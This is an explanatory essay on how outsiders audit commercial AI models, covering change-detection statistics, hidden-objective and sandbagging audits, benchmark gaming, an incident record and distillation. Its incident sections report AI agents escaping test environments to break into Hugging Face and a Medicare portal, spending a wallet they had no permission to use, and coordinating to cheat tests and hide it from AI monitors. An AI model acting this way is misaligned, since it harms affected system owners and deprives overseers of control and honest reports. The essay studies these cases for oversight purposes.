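A published score describes a model as it was on the day of the test. The developer can later change the model under the same name, or a reseller can substitute a cheaper one. Outsiders without access to the weights can still check whether the answers have changed. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, this requires a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

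Suppose a tester sends the prompt "Name a fruit" 100 times on Monday and 100 times on Friday, with the same settings:

| Answer | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 60 | 40 |
| Mango | 30 | 45 |
| Banana | 10 | 15 |

1. The tester measures how far apart the samples are. One simple measure adds up the differences (20 + 15 + 5 = 40) and halves the total, which gives 20 answers out of 100, or 0.20.
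2. The tester mixes all 200 answers together and deals them at random into two new groups of 100. Any difference between these groups is due to chance.
3. The tester repeats the shuffle thousands of times and counts how often the difference reaches 0.20. With these numbers, it happens in about 1 percent of shuffles.
4. An unchanged model would thus rarely produce such a gap, and the tester concludes that the model has probably changed.

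A tester who ran this test daily at a 1 percent significance level would still get three or four false alarms a year. If the seller sends only a fifth of the requests to a different model, the difference shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the tester needs about 25 times as many answers to detect it.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and journalists reported that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the test numbers were prime, so a model that had switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would show the same fall without losing any skill. The revised paper included composite numbers and reported a fall from 84 to 51 percent.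 It also found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as given had dropped from 52 to 10 percent, mostly because the newer version put formatting marks around it. Researchers could tell from the outputs that GPT-4 had changed, but they needed further work to understand what the change meant.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin turned the problem into a proper two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*, published in 2024. They studied companies that rent out access to Meta's open-weight Llama models. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar answers are within each sample and between the two:

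D² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If identical answers count as 1 and different answers as 0, the fruit example gives 0.46 + 0.385 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.065. Two samples from the same model would give a value near zero. For longer answers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the texts position by position. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time. Of the 31 commercial services they tested, 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's weights. A company may cause a mismatch without committing fraud, by compressing a model to run it more cheaply or by making a software error.

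In 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Will Cai and colleagues, found that tests based on text alone often fail to detect when a provider uses a slightly compressed model or mixes one in for only some requests. Some APIs also return the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, showed the same year that tracking these for a single word of output can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many sellers don't provide the probabilities, so in 2026 the group published a method that doesn't need them, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the weights can alter which one the model picks.

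Gao, Liang and Guestrin could tell which services deviated because they had Meta's weights for comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI has a reference copy of GPT-6 Astra, but an outsider can compare Friday's answers with Monday's, or the Astra on OpenAI's own API with the one sold through Amazon's cloud service. Such a comparison could show that the two versions differ, but not whether either is the model OpenAI tested for its launch figures.

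### What weights and training data add

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue against relying on purchased access. An auditor who can only send text has to guess which of an astronomical number of possible inputs might cause trouble. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and follow the most promising changes. That auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a skill that seems absent comes back, which would suggest that the developer had only suppressed it.

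Casper and colleagues add that a product often has several parts. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the user sees the same message either way. The difference matters if someone steals the weights or finds a way round the filter. A model's account of why it gave an answer may also be wrong. They also call for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. In response to the objection that this would expose trade secrets, they suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through secure software, privileged access that no subscription includes.

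A tester who runs 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without seeing a certain behaviour can be 95 percent confident only that it occurs less than about once in 1,000 such conversations. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million conversations. Even then, the tester would miss behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase they never tried. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

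*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested how much deeper access helps in practice. The researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to deny doing so when asked. The model also exploited quirks it had only seen in the documents, which indicated that it had learned the general aim.

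Four teams had three days to examine a model with a hidden aim, and they didn't know what they were looking for. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the aim. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. The fourth team had only API access and didn't find the aim.

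This is suggestive, but one game with four teams is limited evidence. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. Reading the training documents may have helped more than looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues later got the model to reveal what it knew about its quirks by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to deny them didn't apply. This method needs only text input and output, but most commercial chat services don't allow it.

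*AuditBench*, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, repeated the idea on a larger scale, and the results were less clear. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated them with different tools in different runs. It did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to produce a wide variety of prompts. Tools for looking inside the model helped in some cases, but the agent often failed to make good use of what they revealed. The usefulness of access to weights depends on the methods for reading them, and so far clever questioning often works better.

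Testing a model's answers may not reveal abilities it hides. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that deliberately underperform. One team trained some models to do badly on certain tests, and another tried to distinguish these from models that were simply weaker. Looking only at answers didn't work, because the deceptive models imitated weak ones too well. Examining the models' internal activity worked somewhat better in some cases. Further training on a single correct example reliably brought back the hidden skill, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A buyer could try such training only if the seller offers it as a service.

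Casper and colleagues are therefore right that finding no faults through purchased access can't certify a model as safe. The experiments give less support to the idea that white-box access would make certification possible with current tools. Black-box testing is often enough to expose a fault, though not to rule one out, and any customer can try to reproduce the result.

### Scores for a model that buyers can't use

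A benchmark score is useful to the public only if the tested model is the one on sale. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, citing a high rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That rank came from an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

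Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, showed that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena in the months before the launch. Developers could choose which results to make public, and this alone inflates scores. If 27 variants are equally good but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. The paper also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Developers could use that data to tune their models to voters' tastes. The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models, and they disputed some of the calculations. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticised.

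Outsiders caught the Maverick swap because the released weights let anyone run the model. With a closed model, they could have made the comparison only if the seller offered the same version through its API.

Safeguards create the opposite problem, because they can make the underlying model look weaker than it is. Sellers block many requests about hacking or biological weapons, and their terms of use may forbid attempts to get around the block. Suppose an outsider gives a model 100 hacking tasks, the safeguards stop 70, and the model solves 27 of the other 30. The model scores 27 percent if blocked tasks count as failures. It scores 90 percent if they are left out, but the 30 that got through were probably the most harmless. Neither figure measures what the model could do for someone who stole it or defeated its safeguards.

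Some products pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. Zapier excludes "Claude Fable 5.1 (with Opus 5 Fallback)" from its rankings as not directly comparable, since a score for that combination wouldn't measure either model alone.

The developer can measure its own models without these obstacles. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. Customers can't switch those safeguards off, so they can't repeat the test.

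## How mass use brings misbehaviour to light

A short calculation shows how much use it takes to bring a rare failure to light.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million uses. If *p* is this failure rate and each use carries the same risk, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single use goes well, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n uses do.

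| Uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If a model misbehaves in one of every million conversations, a test of ten thousand conversations, which is large for most outside researchers, would have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. Customers of a popular chatbot can hold ten million conversations in a day, which would produce about ten cases on average.

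In practice the risk varies from use to use, because failures cluster around particular tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which its models had broken into real computer systems, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, so a tester who left that exercise out would have found only two. Customers bring a much wider range of tasks than any test suite, and that range may help reveal misbehaviour as much as the number of customers does.

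### From a failure to a public report

Someone also has to recognise the failure and tell others about it. Suppose one customer in ten who meets the one-in-a-million failure recognises it, and one in a hundred of those publishes it. Ten million uses then produce about ten failures but only a 1 percent chance of a public report. A billion uses raise that chance to 63 percent.

Some users are much better placed to recognise a failure than others. A researcher writing in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models on sale that do sloppy work and oversell it. The researcher often gives them very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and thinks this makes the problem both more common and more visible. A customer who asks for a dinner recipe may never see this problem.

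A single report of misbehaviour may not convince anyone, but thousands of people describing the same fault in the same week are harder to dismiss. In August 2026 an Australian man told the country's public broadcaster that his AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too early, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The government's cyber agency, ASD (2026), cited the story in a warning the next day. But ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that many readers doubted the story because the man worked for a company that sells AI products.

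A developer can reach these volumes without customers. Its employees can use agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. If 2,000 employees each run ten agents, and each agent does 50 tasks a day, that makes a million uses a day. After its July search, Anthropic went through about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, according to its later assessment of the incidents. A failure that occurs once in a million runs would appear about 480 times in a collection of that size.

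Customers' independence therefore does more to expose misbehaviour than their number does. They don't work for the developer, and most can post a screenshot without asking permission. An employee who sees the same failure can tell a manager, but the manager may have a reason to keep it quiet, such as an upcoming launch.

### Seven entries from the record

The first three entries below concern products on sale. The other four concern models in internal use or testing.

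| What happened | Who noticed | When the public learned | What the company then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made ChatGPT flatter its users, April 2025 | Users | Within days | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| The chatbot Grok raised a racial conspiracy theory in unrelated replies, May 2025 | Users of the social network X | The same day | xAI blamed an unauthorised change and published Grok's instructions |
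| Claude's answers got worse, including in the coding product Claude Code, August 2025 | Users | Complaints from early August; Anthropic confirmed a fault in September | Anthropic fixed three bugs and explained them |
| OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | The attack on July 16, OpenAI's part in it on July 21 | OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the main model |
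| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal, June or July 2026 | OpenAI | September 24 | OpenAI had emailed the government on September 10 and later briefed officials |
| Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Anthropic | Three on July 30, the fourth in September | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, told those affected and engaged METR to investigate |
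| OpenAI listed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, January to October 2026 | Mostly OpenAI | By mid-October | OpenAI cut off live internet access in training and extended its monitoring |

### Faults that customers noticed

The ChatGPT update changed GPT-4o, then the product's standard model. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the update. The model did well on the company's usual evaluations, and the small group of users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. OpenAI had released the update by April 25. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes users'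 complaints about the model's tone. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

This fault was common enough for a handful of testers to sense, and some did. OpenAI could weigh their unease against good scores and launch anyway, but it couldn't dismiss the many people who posted examples in public. The trial also shows that use alone isn't enough to expose a problem, since people who enjoy flattery may not report it as a fault.

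Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers many questions in public posts on X, so readers can compare its replies without pooling private conversations. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people noticed within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission, and it began to publish those instructions. Because of this, journalists could check the instructions when Grok praised Hitler in July. They found a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them.

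The loss of quality in Claude took longer to diagnose. Anthropic's September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traces it to bugs in the systems that run the models. The first appeared on August 5 and initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one request misrouted. After one misrouted request, a user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had constant trouble while others noticed nothing wrong.

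Users were complaining by early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted. Customers were right that there was a problem. Many also suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving them a worse model to save money. The company denied this, and customers had no way to check.

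### Failures outside the product

OpenAI was measuring its agents' ability to hack when they escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and July 13, 2026. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own anomaly detection, which uses AI to sort security signals, caught the intrusion. The company announced the attack without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

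The day after that announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on July 19 led the company to look into its agents' behaviour, and on July 20 it found that they had collected login credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

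OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Around May 26, an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. Staff who responded to an alert on June 27 linked the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of a system that supplied software to the test environment. They shut the system down, and testing resumed two days later. According to the technical report, leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. OpenAI had enough runs and logs to spot the behaviour, but nobody outside the company could see the warning signs and ask why testing continued.

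OpenAI did not sell the research model that carried out most of the attack, and says it never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, but without the commercial version's safeguards. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the behaviour. If so, buyers of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have discovered this failure by using it, even though they were using the same underlying model.

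In the Medicare case, the target didn't notice the breach. The portal held statistics on health spending, and the agent got into files behind it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the breach exposed no personal information. OpenAI told the government by emailing a department's general address. Officials weren't confident that they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22. An official inquiry will examine why Australia's security agencies missed the breach. ABC News doesn't name the model, so it's unclear from its report whether customers could buy it.

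Even the date of the breach is uncertain. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it happened on July 18, according to ABC News, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) dates it to June. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected.

Anthropic's four incidents happened in hacking exercises that it regularly runs before releasing a model. A partner company had mistakenly left the exercises connected to the internet. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and a research model for internal use. Anthropic has sold finished versions of the three named models, but it was testing all four without the safeguards in customers' versions. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations affected by the first three incidents,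 the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had believed the exercise was a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard signs that their targets were real and been reckless in pursuing the task. It was most concerned about Mythos 5 and published that model's transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of one incident.

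The 19 cases on OpenAI's list are also a mixture. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that six cases published on September 16 arose during training or evaluation, and *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes the models as unreleased. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers four that followed in October. All four dated from June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something during a test with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. That case did not come to light because the model was on sale in some form, since the behaviour occurred in OpenAI's test and not in a customer's conversation.

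Outsiders can sometimes find an internal failure without the company's help. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits and that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators had been deleting the pages since June. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already shared. The researchers didn't need an OpenAI account to discover the activity because the agents had left traces in a public place.

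Testers with special access found another case, in a test that an ordinary customer could not have set up. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions in its security tests, and one had created fake online identities, as Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 was running without its usual safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

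### Six days inside OpenAI

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events on its own systems, but the agents' reasoning and messages were in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI let three outsiders examine them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

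Cotra described the findings in *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview by Patel (2026). OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking problems, perhaps 30 to 40 percent of which were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents found a makeshift message board and sent 70,000 messages on it. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any problem in the test, and they spent the next five days working out how to hide the cheating from the AI they expected to review their work. Hugging Face could reconstruct the break-in from its side, but it could not have learned why the agents did it.

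Wijk and colleagues say they have noted anything else important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed. The larger limit was that they covered only June 26 to July 13. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the events of July 19, when agents running a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. The public has only OpenAI's account of both, in its technical report. Unlike air-accident investigators, who can demand evidence by law, these three investigators depended on OpenAI's permission.

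### Comparing the delays

The faults in ChatGPT and Grok became public within days. Claude's users complained almost from the start, though Anthropic took about a month to confirm the problem. The attack on Hugging Face became public five days after it began, and OpenAI's part in it after ten days. If the Medicare breach happened on July 18, the public learned of it 68 days later. The payment from the cryptocurrency wallet became public after about 16 weeks, and Anthropic's January incident after more than seven months.

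The delay was days for the sold models and months for the unsold ones, but the two groups contain different kinds of fault. Customers see flattery on their screens, while a break-in may occur in a handful of more than a hundred thousand runs. A fair comparison would need the same fault in a sold model and an unsold one, and none of these cases provides it.

Harm in private conversations can also stay hidden for months when a product is sold to the public. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and most people learned of them when the parents sued OpenAI in late August. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The delay of more than four months was longer than in several of the internal cases, although ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time.

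The known internal cases are also a selected sample, because most of them affected someone else's systems, were voluntarily disclosed by the company, or both. A model that deceived only its developer's staff could remain unknown to the public indefinitely. Mills reported that unreleased models were behind some of the most serious publicly known incidents, but that does not show how many more there were.

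METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much depends on the companies. It contains 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that asked to remain anonymous | 2 |

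None of the 44 incidents comes from a customer's own public report, although METR believes most of the 24 in the middle two rows happened in real use. METR included public incidents only if someone had described them in enough detail, and customers seldom do. It warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught.

Secret cases also distort the average delay before disclosure. An incident from June 2026 that stays secret for a year can't enter the record before June 2027, so any average calculated now leaves out the longest delays. This affects sold models too, but less where customers can see the fault.

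The dates do support the narrower conclusion that the public learns sooner when someone outside the company notices an incident. Hugging Face noticed the attack and published within days, while the companies' own searches found older incidents only months later. Hugging Face's disclosure also helped to prompt those searches. It led to OpenAI's announcement on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. OpenAI also created its public list of cases after the attack. Outsiders therefore know much of what they do about these internal failures because one victim had good security monitoring. A victim could expose a firm that sells no access in the same way, if it could trace the attack.

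### What only the developer can see

Customers can report faults but can't tell how common they are. Ten thousand complaints might come from ten million conversations or from ten billion, which would make the failure rate a thousand times lower. The developer knows the number of conversations and can also search for failures that nobody reported.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Customers could not have worked out this figure themselves, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the conversations or a sample of them.

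OpenAI has also described using AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, and then checking whether the model did something wrong. Models were about twice as likely to have broken the company's rules for their behaviour in conversations with such a decline. OpenAI can group thousands of bad conversations to find what they have in common, which a user who sees only one cannot do.

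A developer with complete logs can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked the transcripts that contained its fourth incident. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and they failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors, which are themselves AI models, accepted this.

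Privacy is a good reason for companies not to publish the logs. People discuss their illnesses, marriages and unfinished inventions with chatbots, and removing names may not be enough to hide who they are. Privacy also limits what the developer can see. OpenAI searches only the conversations of users whose settings let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic said its privacy rules had made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate, because engineers couldn't freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

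Summaries can protect users while giving the public some of this information. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that has a model summarise conversations, groups the summaries by topic and hides any group with too few users. Outsiders can learn a good deal from the results, but Anthropic decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

Researchers can also collect conversations themselves. WildChat, a dataset from 2024, contains a million conversations that any researcher can study. The participants got free use of the models in ChatGPT and agreed to let the researchers keep and share what they wrote. But people who know that strangers will read their messages probably leave out the most private ones. The dataset is also too small to reliably catch very rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has only a 63 percent chance of appearing in it.

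## Why selling also gives reasons to hide

A rival can buy the same access as any other customer, send the model a million questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor who does it without permission gets some of the benefit of the developer's research for the price of an API bill. A company that sells access therefore has reason to limit what customers can see. Because it can't reliably tell a rival from a researcher, the limits often apply to both.

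### From visible reasoning to summaries

A model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is especially useful to a rival. If the rival wants to teach its own model to multiply, the reasoning behind 17 × 24 = 408 (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408) is more useful than the answer alone because it shows a method that works for other numbers. A safety researcher can use the same kind of text to discover that a model planned to mislead its user.

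Until September 2024, a customer who asked a chatbot to work step by step could read every step, because the steps were part of the answer. OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. ChatGPT showed a summary of that reasoning, and the API showed none of it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that customers paid for text they couldn't read.

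OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives user experience, "competitive advantage" and monitoring as reasons for hiding a model's raw reasoning from customers. OpenAI may want to search the reasoning for signs that a model is manipulating someone. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the reasoning to follow company rules or please users. But reasoning without that training may contain things the company doesn't want customers to read. This argument would hold even if OpenAI had no competitors, but hiding the reasoning means that only OpenAI can monitor it.

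Anthropic at first made the opposite choice. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that customers could read the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company had looked for deception by checking for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers, and now customers could do the same. The announcement listed as drawbacks that people might use the reasoning to find ways around the safeguards, and that models might learn to hide their thoughts if they knew others would read them. It did not list copying by rivals as a drawback.

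Three months later, both Anthropic and Google were moving to summaries:

| Date | Product | What customers could see | Company's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | A summary in ChatGPT, nothing in the API | User experience, competitive advantage, monitoring |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raw reasoning, with rare exceptions | Trust, alignment research, interest |
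| May 2025 | Claude 4 models | Summaries of long reasoning | Preventing misuse |
| May 2025 | Google's Gemini app and AI Studio | Summaries | A better experience for app users |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 in the API | Nothing by default, a summary on request | Preventing misuse, faster responses |

The change was small at first. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers, describes the summaries for Claude 4, and the company said at launch that only about 5 percent of reasoning was long enough to need one. Google met more resistance because programmers had used the raw text in AI Studio, its site for developers, to debug their software. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google representative replied that very few people read the raw text in the Gemini app. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging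 blind* identifies him as Kilpatrick. He didn't mention rivals, but he agreed that developers had good uses for the raw text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio.

By November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returned the raw text of a model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. A separate model summarises it, and customers can't check what the summary leaves out. They can tell roughly how much the model reasoned, because they pay for all of its reasoning. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers summaries. For its GPT-5 models, customers must verify their organisation to get even the summaries, according to a reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

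### The distillation campaigns

The fear of copying has some basis. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

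DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. This could produce useful training text without revealing the original reasoning. Another method revealed the original reasoning, which Anthropic's API gives customers in encrypted form. Customers send the encrypted copy back with their next message so that the model can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation.

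For Fable 5.2, the API now returns an error if anything before the encrypted text has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the encrypted text. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to include their internal reasoning in an answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". A researcher who wants to know why Claude did something strange might well make the same request as someone trying to distill the model.

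In September 2026 the US government backed the companies' account. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, but presented no direct evidence that it directed the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development.

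The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China, and the White House had already made distillation a trade issue in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. But the claims are detailed, and Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers had already seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

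Anthropic also argues that distillation is a security risk because a copied model probably won't keep the original's safeguards. A rival could then release a model that helps with hacking or biological weapons, which could harm people who never used either model. This concern doesn't depend on Anthropic's revenue, but it leads to the same restrictions.

It's less clear how much hiding the reasoning helps. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, whose raw reasoning customers could never see. If that's true, the answers and whatever reasoning Moonshot could reconstruct were still worth taking. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, but a determined rival can look for a way around it. Researchers who follow the rules have no access to the raw text.

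### How output scores reveal a model's size

Sellers have also restricted some of the numbers that came with a model's answers. Before a language model picks the next token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which can contain about 100,000 tokens. The model calculates these scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. A wider model usually has more weights, so the width is a clue to the model's size.

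Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a customer could work out the width from the scores. Imagine a model with a width of two. For each prompt, it calculates two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and turns them into scores for four words using fixed rules:

apple = a, mango = b, banana = a + b, pear = 2a − b.

A customer doesn't know the rules or the internal numbers, and sees only the scores:

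| Prompt | Apple | Mango | Banana | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 10 |

In every column, the score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1, plus the score for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows. If the width were three, the third row would almost certainly not be a mixture of the first two. The customer can therefore find the width, two, by counting the rows that aren't mixtures of earlier ones.

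The number of such independent rows is the rank of the table. If *Q* is the table of scores, *H* holds the internal numbers for each prompt and *W* holds the fixed rules, then

Q = HW, so rank(Q) ≤ h,

where *h* is the width. The rank can't exceed *h* because *H* has only *h* columns. With enough varied prompts it normally equals *h*. Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues looked instead for the point at which new rows added almost nothing except rounding error. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047.

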